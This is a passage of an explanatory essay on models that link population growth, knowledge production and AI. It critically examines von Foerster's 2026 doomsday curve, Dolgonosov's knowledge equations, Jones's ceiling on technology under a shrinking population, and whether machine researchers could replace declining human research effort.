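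Output per hour also rises for reasons unrelated to new knowledge. Companies raise it when they buy more equipment for each worker or meet higher demand without hiring. TFP removes the effect of extra equipment but not that of better-run firms. Much of the technology that spread in 2025 came from research completed before language models were available. If AI raised productivity that year, it probably did so mostly by helping people with ordinary work.

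Some results of faster research would hardly appear in these figures. Conversable Economist suggests that better health may matter more to people than AI's effect on growth. A drug that gives a retired person ten more healthy years is worth a great deal to that person but does not raise output per hour.

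## Models that link population growth to knowledge

Growth models usually take population size as given. Others make it part of a loop in which more people produce more knowledge, and more knowledge allows the world to feed more people. In the best-known curve in this literature, population reaches infinity on 13 November 2026.

### The doomsday curve

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted them with the formula

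N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. In late 2026 the bottom of the fraction reaches zero and N becomes infinite. They gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reports.

This kind of growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the population doubles in about half the time left before the final date, whereas an exponentially growing population always takes the same time to double. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the next doubling would have taken about 33 years. Under the same formula, the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026).

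Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people differ from other animals because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might live better and grow faster. Their formula fitted estimates of past population with a typical error of 7%. It also gives a date when the population becomes infinite, and they calculated that Napoleon could have used it to predict that date to within 30 years.

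Von Foerster and his colleagues did not expect famine, because technology had always kept pace with population growth. They said their great-great-grandchildren would instead be "squeezed to death". To prevent this, they proposed a control mechanism that would hold families at a little over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed the doomsday date and expected a limit of this kind to take hold.

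### Deriving the curve

Two assumptions are enough to produce a hyperbola. The first is that each person adds knowledge at a constant rate w, so that dA/dt = w · N. The second is that each new unit of knowledge raises the population the world can feed by a fixed percentage k, so that dN/dA = k · N. Multiplying the two gives

dN/dt = k · w · N²

and the solution is N = 1 / (k · w · (T − t)), where T is the date at which N becomes infinite. The percentage growth rate is k · w · N, so it rises in step with the population. With the 1960 constants, and the exponent rounded to 1, a world of 300 million people grows by 0.17% a year, a world of one billion by 0.56% and a world of three billion by 1.7%.

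The second assumption has to be about percentage increases in population, because if each unit of knowledge fed the same number of extra people, the population would grow exponentially and never reach infinity.

The economist Michael Kremer reached the same curve in 1993 from slightly different assumptions. More people means more potential inventors, and ideas are non-rival, so Kremer made the percentage growth of technology proportional to the population, g = θ · N. This is Romer's equation with the whole population in place of the researchers. He also assumed that technology limits population, so that the two grow at proportional rates. The percentage growth of the population is then proportional to N, as before. But each person's output of new knowledge is no longer constant, because dA/dt = θ · N · A means that each person adds θ · A, which rises with the stock of knowledge.

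Korotayev (2005), in *A Compact Macromodel of World System Evolution*, reduced this reasoning to two equations:

dN/dt = a · (b · A − N) · N

dA/dt = c · N · A

Here b · A is the number of people the Earth can support, a sets how fast the population moves towards that number, and c is each person's contribution to the growth of knowledge. Starting from 545 million people in 1650 and calculating year by year, Korotayev accounted for 99.78% of the variation in population estimates up to 1962. A run starting in 500 BCE accounted for 99.66%, and one starting in about 25,000 BCE for 96.2%.

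These percentages are less impressive than they look, because Korotayev chose c separately for each run to get the best fit. His value is about 0.04 for the run from 500 BCE but 0.32 for a run from 10,000 to 500 BCE. He explains the poorer fit in the early period by saying that regions were isolated from one another. Four isolated regions together make four times as many inventions as one, but each can use only its own. By the first millennium BCE, ironworking could spread from the Atlantic to the Pacific within a few centuries. The argument is sensible, but it implies that each person contributed less to world knowledge in the early period, whereas the fitted value is eight times larger.

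The population record also cannot show which set of assumptions is right, because constant output per person and output that rises with knowledge both lead to growth proportional to N².

### Why the curve broke

World population followed the hyperbola until about 1962, according to Korotayev. Alan MacEachern, a historian whom Gibbs interviewed, says that the 1960 formula stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. Both can be true, because the growth rate fell below the curve decades before the total population did. The formula gives 6.9 billion people for the start of 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and 54 billion for the middle of 2023, when there were about 8.1 billion.

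The second assumption failed. People went on producing knowledge, but they had fewer children even though the world could feed more people. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for this choice. *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (红星新闻, 2026) reports that Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate world fertility at about 2.2 births per woman or lower, roughly the level at which a generation replaces itself. Von Foerster and his colleagues wanted families of this size, which came about without their control mechanism.

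In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) tested the hyperbolic curve on data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. If the population N grows hyperbolically, 1/N falls to zero in a straight line, so a plot of 1/N against time shows when hyperbolic growth starts and stops. Yakovenko found a single straight line only from about 1700 to 2000. Extended forward, that line reaches zero in 2030, which would mean an infinite population. Before 1700 the population grew much more slowly than the line implies, which contradicts the 1960 claim that one formula covers two thousand years.

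The date at which the models reach infinity depends on the data and the method. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, estimated it at 2052, plus or minus ten years.

After 2000 the line bends away from zero. Yakovenko describes the bend with

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

where C is 263 billion person-years. The population then peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. The fall comes from his choice of formula, which is symmetrical, so the population 32 years after the peak has to equal the population 32 years before it. Yakovenko rejects an older formula by Kapitza, in which the population levels off, because it puts the fastest growth in 2030, and growth had already peaked decades earlier.

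His forecast of the peak already looks doubtful. His data put the population at 8.06 billion in 2023, and the world has been adding roughly 70 million people a year, so the population passed 8.23 billion around the start of 2026. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of 9.0 billion in 2056, and the UN's 2024 projection was 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

Yakovenko also derives hyperbolic growth from two equations much like Korotayev's, in which population and the achievements of civilisation each speed the other's growth. But for the years after 1700 he measures those achievements by the extra carbon dioxide in the air. Its concentration rose by about 17.7 parts per million for every additional billion people between 1700 and 2000, which fits the equations. He concludes that fossil fuels drove the acceleration. The population curve therefore fits about as well with coal and oil in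 the equations as with knowledge, so a good fit is weak evidence for either explanation.

### The threshold of an information society

Boris Dolgonosov, an independent researcher in Haifa, looked at knowledge directly. Dolgonosov (2025), in *Modeling the Knowledge Production Function Based on Bibliometric Information*, measures A by counting documents and starts from dA/dt = w · N, where N is the whole population. The constant w in the simple derivation becomes a function of the stock:

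w = w0 · (1 + h · A)^ε

When A is close to zero, output per person is w0. When A is very large, output per person grows in proportion to A^ε. Dolgonosov keeps ε between 0 and 1 because, if ε were above 1, knowledge would reach infinity at a finite date even with a constant population.

His threshold is a knowledge level of 1/h. He calls a society below it "pre-information" and one above it an "information society". The transition is gradual. If ε is 1, output per person at the threshold is twice w0. Far below the threshold, output per person is nearly constant, and the simple derivation of the hyperbola applies.

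He fitted the equation to patent applications, scientific articles, new book titles in 30 countries, and the world's total information storage capacity in exabytes (billions of gigabytes).

| Measure | Period | ε | Threshold | Date crossed | Rise in yearly output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information storage | 1986–2007 | 1 | 2.05 exabytes | 1983 | 63 times |
| Patents | 1985–2020 | 1 | 20.4 million | 1989 | 2.69 times |
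| Articles | 2000–2018 | 0.76 | None | – | 2.15 times |
| Books | 1950–1996 | 0.58 | None | – | 2.03 times |

Per million people, annual patent applications rose from 157 to 423 and annual articles from 175 to 376. Dolgonosov concludes from the two dates in the table that the world became an information society in the 1980s.

The storage date is weak evidence about knowledge because most of the capacity held pictures, films and copies. By his own estimate, all the patents, articles and books would have filled about a millionth of that capacity in 2007. The date also comes from a fit to only four data points, for 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007, and falls three years before the first.

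Articles and books have no threshold, because the best fit makes h infinitely large. Dolgonosov instead uses the date by which people working at the first year's rate would have doubled the starting stock. This date is 2016 for articles and 1982 for books. But it depends on when the data begin, so a series of articles that started earlier would give an earlier date.

The remaining date, for patents, depends on how many existed in 1985. Dolgonosov had no count, so he estimated 15.7 million by relating yearly patents to world GDP and GDP to population, extending both relationships back to 1900, and adding up the results. The yearly figures show only how output rose as new patents accumulated, so an error in the 1985 stock shifts the threshold by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the true stock was 5 million higher, the same data give a threshold of 15.4 million, crossed around 1977,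 and if it was 5 million lower, they give 25.4 million, crossed around 1999.

Dolgonosov's model accounts for more than 99% of the variation in every case, but this is not conclusive evidence for the model, because he fitted the equation to running totals, which rise smoothly even when the yearly figures fluctuate. He acknowledges that the series are short, from 19 years for articles to 47 for books, and calls the results for books approximate.

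He argues that population stopped following the hyperbola because output per person was no longer constant. But in the simple derivation, rising output per person (w) makes population grow faster than the hyperbola, and actual population has grown more slowly. His later work avoids this problem by assuming a path for knowledge production and calculating population from it, so that higher output per person means fewer people. Falling fertility is a simpler explanation, and demographers can observe it.

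### Rising output per person and falling research productivity

Dolgonosov found that output per person more than doubled for every kind of document, while Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell almost everywhere. The two results are compatible, mainly because Dolgonosov divides output by the whole population.

Suppose a country of a million people has 1,000 researchers, who each produce one document every five years, or 200 documents a year in total. If the country trains another 1,700 researchers who work at the same pace, the total rises to 540. Output per person in the population is then 2.7 times as high, although no researcher has become more productive.

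Growth in the share of people doing research may also explain much of the rise in patents per person. If world research effort grew from 1985 to 2020 at the 4.3% a year that Bloom and colleagues found for the United States, it rose 4.4-fold while the population rose 1.6-fold, so effort per person rose about 2.7-fold. Patents per person rose by about the same factor, so patents per unit of research effort would have stayed roughly constant. The close match is partly luck, because the growth rate comes from one country and mostly from an earlier period.

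Dolgonosov assumes that the share of people who produce knowledge is constant. He cites Dong and colleagues, who found departures from this in individual countries, but he expects these departures to average out across the world. Averaging can remove differences between countries but not a rise that most of them share.

The second difference is between absolute and percentage growth. By Dolgonosov's figures, the world added about 770,000 patents to a stock of 15.9 million in 1985, which is growth of 4.8%. In 2020 it added 3.3 million to a stock of 78.5 million, or 4.2%. If research effort rose 4.4-fold in between, research productivity fell by about 80%, even though patents per person nearly tripled.

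In the knowledge production function, with λ at 1, new knowledge per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β), where A is the stock of knowledge, so the value of ε at large stocks corresponds to 1 − β. Dolgonosov's fits imply a β of 0 for patents, 0.24 for articles and 0.42 for books, compared with more than 3 for the US economy. The fits use the whole population in place of the number of researchers, S, so an increase in the share of people who do research looks like an effect of accumulated knowledge, which lowers β. Counting documents instead of measuring growth lowers it further.

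### An equation for the AI era

Dolgonosov (2026), in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, adds forces that hold knowledge back. Writing v for the amount of new knowledge per year, he sets

dv/dt = a · v² · (1 − b · v) − c · v

The letters have new meanings here. The first term represents existing knowledge producing more knowledge, with strength a. Alone, it would make v grow hyperbolically. The factor in brackets represents limits from energy, money, materials and the environment, which stop growth as v approaches 1/b. The last term represents the loss of knowledge, at a rate of c per year, as it becomes obsolete or people lose it among false and useless information.

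Dividing by v gives the percentage growth of knowledge production, a · v · (1 − b · v) − c. The positive part is largest when v is half of its ceiling, where it equals a/(4b). If c is greater than that, production shrinks from any starting point until it stops. Growth therefore requires

4 · b · c < a

and also a high enough start. When v is too small, feedback is weaker than loss and production dies out even if the inequality holds. When v is too high for the limits, it falls to a lower level and stays there. With a constant output per person, the same equation describes the population, which can grow to a plateau, shrink to one or disappear.

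Dolgonosov fitted the equation to international patent applications, which the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, has received since 1978. He left out the first 20 years as a start-up period. The fit gives a = 0.833 per million applications, b = 3.33 years per million and c = 0.01 a year. With these values, 4bc is 0.13, well below a, and the equation predicts that filings level off near 290,000 a year, about where they have been since 2020.

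The inequality holds by a wide margin, but the starting condition is only just met. Dolgonosov begins the curve in 1900, 78 years before the system existed, at 15,000 applications a year. With his coefficients, production falls to zero from any starting value below about 12,500. The loss rate is also his own rough estimate, based on technologies lasting about 100 years. If they lasted 80 years and nothing else changed, patenting in the model would shrink from 1900 until it stopped. Refitting the other coefficients might avoid this, but it would mean choosing among several possible histories of the years before 1978, for which there are no records.

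He divides history into three eras. Based on the population curve, he ends the pre-information era in the 1960s or 1970s, although his earlier paper put the change in the 1980s. The information era lasts until the early 2020s, and the AI era is now beginning. He treats AI as a tool that makes people more productive and does not count machines among the producers of knowledge.

In the AI era he expects a to rise and patent filings to start growing again, but he assumes this effect rather than estimating it. The patent curve he fitted had levelled off before engineers used AI widely. He also cites the growing size of the models behind ChatGPT and the growing market for AI, but these measure what companies put into AI and what customers pay for it, not how much knowledge it produces.

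Dolgonosov's only direct sign of faster knowledge production is a yearly count of arXiv papers, which rises from about 22,000 in 2020 to 34,000 in 2024. He took the totals from a third-party web page, and they are far too low. QbitAI's figures, cited earlier, give 20,569 submissions for September 2024 alone, a pace of nearly 250,000 a year. arXiv also numbers its papers in order within each month, and his own paper was number 29,179 in July 2026. He did not fit the equation to this series, so the error does not affect his coefficients. Submissions have surged, but the model would count even a paper that adds little as a full unit of knowledge.

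Dolgonosov also expects AI to increase the other two coefficients, because it uses a great deal of energy and spreads false information. If AI raises a by 50%, and b and c by 25% each, the product bc rises by 56%, slightly more than a, and the world moves a little closer to collapse. If b and c rise by only 20% each, bc rises by 44% and the world moves slightly further from it.

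## Shrinking populations and machine researchers

In the models that link population to knowledge, more people produce more ideas. World population will probably start to fall this century, and the supply of human researchers may eventually fall with it.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, the current edition, projects growth from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then a slow decline to 10.2 billion by 2100. It estimates an 80% chance that the population will peak this century, up from an estimate of about 30% a decade earlier. In 63 countries and areas, home to 28% of the world's people, the population had already peaked before 2024. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. The world's population keeps rising mainly because high birth rates in the past left many young women, and the number of women aged 15 to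 49 will grow until the late 2050s.

Other demographers expect the decline sooner. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a model to 236 countries and put the peak at 9.0 billion in 2056. According to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), 219 of the countries have a downward trend of their own, and none of these trends is levelling off. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, found that where the number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen low, it has not recovered. Policies that encourage births can raise annual birth figures a lot without changing that number much, for example if couples have the same number of children earlier.

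The number of researchers has grown much faster than the population. US research effort rose 4.3% a year, according to Bloom and colleagues, while the population grew a little over 1%. Most of the difference came from a growing share of resources spent on research. That share can keep rising for a while after the population starts to shrink. If the population falls by 1% a year, doubling the share of people who do research makes up for about 70 years of decline.

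### Why knowledge reaches a ceiling

Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what happens if the population shrinks forever. He assumes that everybody occasionally has ideas, so the whole population, N, takes the place of the researchers in the knowledge production function:

g = θ · N^λ · A^(−β)

With λ at 1, three steps lead to his result:

1. If A grows at a rate of g, then A^β grows at a rate of β · g. Multiplying that rate by A^β shows that A^β rises by β · θ · N each year. The difficulty term has cancelled out.
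2. The total future rise in A^β therefore depends only on the sum of N over all future years.
3. If N falls by 1% a year, that sum is finite. All the people who will ever live add up to only as many years of life as today's population would live in 100 years.

So A^β can rise only by a limited amount, and so can A. If g₀ is the growth rate at the start and d is the yearly rate at which the population falls, the highest level that technology can reach is

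A₀ · (1 + β · g₀ / (λ · d))^(1/β)

If β is 3 and g₀ and d are both 1%, the expression in brackets is 4 and its cube root is 1.59, so living standards would level off about 60% above today's. If λ is 3/4 and β is 2, which fit the same data about as well, living standards would level off about 90% above today's. The table uses the first set of values for three populations.

| Population | Technology after 100 years | After 200 years | In the long run |
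|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 1% a year | 1.43 times today's | 1.53 times | Never above 1.59 times |
| Stays constant | 1.59 times | 1.91 times | Rises without limit, but more and more slowly |
| Grows 1% a year | 1.83 times | 2.72 times | Grows by a steady 0.33% a year |

A small population is therefore much less of a problem than a shrinking one. Even a constant population of one million would keep adding to knowledge forever. A shrinking population also faces a ceiling in Romer's version of the equation, where β is zero and a constant population produces constant growth. That ceiling is 2.7 times today's level.

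A 1% annual decline is within the range that current birth rates could produce. Women in the United States have about 1.6 children on average, according to Hear This Idea's *Dean Spears on the Case for People*. If the whole world had that rate permanently, each generation would be about a quarter smaller than the last, and the population would fall by roughly 0.9% a year. The UN projects a decline only about a tenth as fast after the 2080s. If the decline stayed that slow, the ceiling would be 3.1 times the starting level instead of 1.59 times.

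Jones writes that technology takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling. His formula gives those figures if the population falls by 0.5% a year, but the surrounding text assumes 1%, which gives 49 to 73 years.

Governments might respond by encouraging people to have more children. Jones argues that parents have too few from society's point of view, because they do not count the benefit to other people of their children's ideas. But in his model, such policies fail if they come too late. Once few people share a very large stock of knowledge, one more person's ideas add almost nothing, and even the best policy lets the population shrink. In his main example, this happens after growth in technology has slowed to about 0.1% a year.

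Jones also assumes that people never lose knowledge. If knowledge were lost at a constant rate, living standards would eventually fall. He cites Kremer's example of Tasmania, where a small, isolated population lost technology over thousands of years. Kremer thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole.

Jones does not offer his result as a forecast, and he names automation and AI among the things that could prevent it.

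### A better tool or more researchers

Dolgonosov describes two ways to put AI into such a model. If AI is a tool, people still produce all the knowledge but each produces more, so θ rises. If AI systems produce knowledge themselves, the model counts them along with people, so N or S rises. Dolgonosov calls the second approach promising but treats AI as a tool "for now", following a 2021 analysis by Akaev and Sadovnichy. In 2022, Akaev and Sadovnichy, with Korotayev, switched to the second approach in a model of world population in the age of intelligent machines.

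The choice makes a large difference when the number of people is falling. Suppose a world has 100 human researchers and machines that do the work of one more. The number of humans falls by 1% a year, and the number of machines grows by 5% a year. In the first year the world loses one person's work and gains a twentieth of a person's work from the machines. The total stops falling when the machines do a fifth as much work as the people, because 5% of the machine work then equals 1% of the human work. The ratio of machine work to human work rises by about 6% a year, so it takes 51 years to go from 1% to 20%. By then 60 human researchers remain and the machines do the work of 12, for a total of 72. The total returns to its original level in year 84.

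The starting point matters a great deal:

| Machine work at the start, as a share of human work | Total stops falling after | Lowest total, compared with the start | Total passes its starting level in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51 years | 71% | Year 84 |
| 5% | 24 years | 90% | Year 43 |
| 10% | 12 years | 97% | Year 23 |
| 20% or more | Never falls | – | – |

If AI is instead a tool that makes every researcher 5% more productive each year, total research effort grows by about 4% a year from the start. After 51 years, the 60 remaining people do the work of about 720 of today's researchers, ten times as much as in the other version. The gap arises because the tool improves the work of all 100 people, while the machine researchers start as a workforce of one.

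Machine researchers bring faster growth in the long run because they do not depend on the number of people. With β at 3.1 and λ at 1, the steady-growth formula implies that technology eventually grows by 1.6% a year with machine researchers and by 1.3% a year with the tool. Either rate is enough to avoid Jones's ceiling. But the tool needs people to use it, so if people died out, only machine researchers would continue to produce knowledge.

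The 5% rate is only an illustration, and machine labour could grow much faster. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year. If the work done by machine researchers grew at that rate, it would rise from 1% to 20% of human work in less than three years. However, the estimate is about AI development and does not measure how quickly machines could do the work of a field biologist.

### What the forecasts rest on

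Dolgonosov's calculations include no estimate of how much AI raises output per person. His 2025 paper does consider an extreme case in which output per person rises exponentially with knowledge. Knowledge then becomes infinite once people have lived a certain total number of years, and he suggests that AI might make this possible. He gives no date for this, and it might never happen if the population shrinks. If the population fell by 1% a year from today's 8.3 billion, people would live only about 830 billion more years in total, which might not be enough.

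Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025), who treat machines as partners in producing knowledge, forecast in *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity* that AI will reach the level of human intelligence by 2027–2029, with a probability "close to one". They base this on the dates coinciding with that of an "evolutionary singularity", the point at which a hyperbolic curve for the speed of evolution reaches infinity. They expect a period of 15 to 20 years in which humanity could develop in different directions, and they think a "symbiosis" of people and AI would lead in the better direction.

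The agreement between the two dates does not make the forecast nearly certain. The evolutionary date depends on which events in the history of life and civilisation count as milestones, and the population curve that pointed to 2026 shows how such extrapolations can fail. The forecast may still be right, since the AI Futures Project now also expects AI to overtake the best human researchers in 2027, but that group bases its date on measurements of AI's abilities and of its effect on research.

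Kapeliushnikov (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of singularity in economics*, doubts that growth is about to explode. He cites Baumol's cost disease, and argues that an imminent singularity would already be causing unusual changes in the main economic statistics. The second argument is good evidence that an explosion had not begun by 2025, but weaker evidence about the 2030s, because machine researchers that start as a small share of the workforce barely affect the total at first. In the example above, research effort falls for half a century before the machines make it rise again.

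*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) relies on a similar condition. In its growth model, productivity can rise faster than the population falls if research has a strong enough effect on productivity. The assumptions about AI are supposed to determine whether the effect is strong enough.

Machine researchers may also add less than one would expect from their number. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same knowledge production function for AI researchers, with λ at 3/4 and β at 2.4. It also considers that a fast-growing AI workforce might first do the tasks that many researchers can work on at once, leaving fewer of them. In one version, growth depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers, so going from a million researchers to a billion would raise the growth rate by only half, for example from 1% to 1.5%.

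### Whether machines could replace the missing people

Adding people and machines together assumes that an hour of machine work can always replace an hour of human work. There are several reasons to doubt this.

Research depends on people for problems as well as solutions. A disease that affects one person in a million has about 8,300 patients today, so a trial that needs 500 has to recruit 6% of them. In a world of two billion people, it would have to recruit 25%, however many machines were available to design the drug. Some needs might also go unnoticed because fewer people would have them. But many unsolved problems, such as Alzheimer's disease, would remain in a smaller population. Living standards depend on solving each person's problems, and a person in a small population does not have more problems.

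Companies have to recover the cost of research from their customers, which is harder in a smaller market. Jones points out that research in Romer's original model stops altogether when the population is too small. Deloitte estimates that a new drug costs $2.67 billion to develop on average. If a company earned $3,000 from each patient, it would need 890,000 patients to cover that cost. Halving the population could make the drug unprofitable.

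Machine researchers could help by making research cheaper. If they halved the cost of developing the drug, 445,000 patients would be enough. Customers may also become richer. If income per person grows by 1.6% a year while the population falls by 1%, total spending still grows by about 0.6%. Without AI, under Jones's assumptions, income growth starts at 1% and then slows, so the market begins to shrink almost immediately. Governments can also pay for research that companies find unprofitable, as they already do for much basic science.

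The most serious objection is that some research tasks may always need people. Frank Swiaczny, a German demographer interviewed in Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), expects automation and AI to make up for only part of the shortage of workers in ageing countries. In research, people have to volunteer for trials and decide what is worth finding out. They may also refuse to hand over work that machines could do. For instance, patients might not accept a treatment that no human doctor had approved, and many mathematicians do not regard a theorem as finished until people understand it.

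If people and machines are complements, plentiful machine labour cannot make up for a permanent decline in the number of people. If people always do 10% of research tasks, machines do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the formula of Aghion and colleagues implies that research effort is 100 times what the same people could do without machines. But it still falls by 1% a year, as the population does, so Jones's ceiling on technology still applies at a higher level. With β at 3, the ceiling is about 6.7 times today's level of technology if automation happens overnight, and lower if it happens gradually, because the population shrinks in the meantime. If people keep only 1% of the tasks, the ceiling is about 31 times today's level.

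Continued automation can remove the ceiling. With the same elasticity, machines have to take over 0.5% of the remaining human tasks each year to keep research effort constant while the number of people falls by 1%. If they take over 1% a year, technology grows by 0.33% a year in the long run, the same as if the population grew by 1% a year without further automation. Tasks that people refuse to hand over limit automation just as much as tasks that machines cannot do. People may become more willing to hand them over, though, especially if nobody would otherwise be left to do them.
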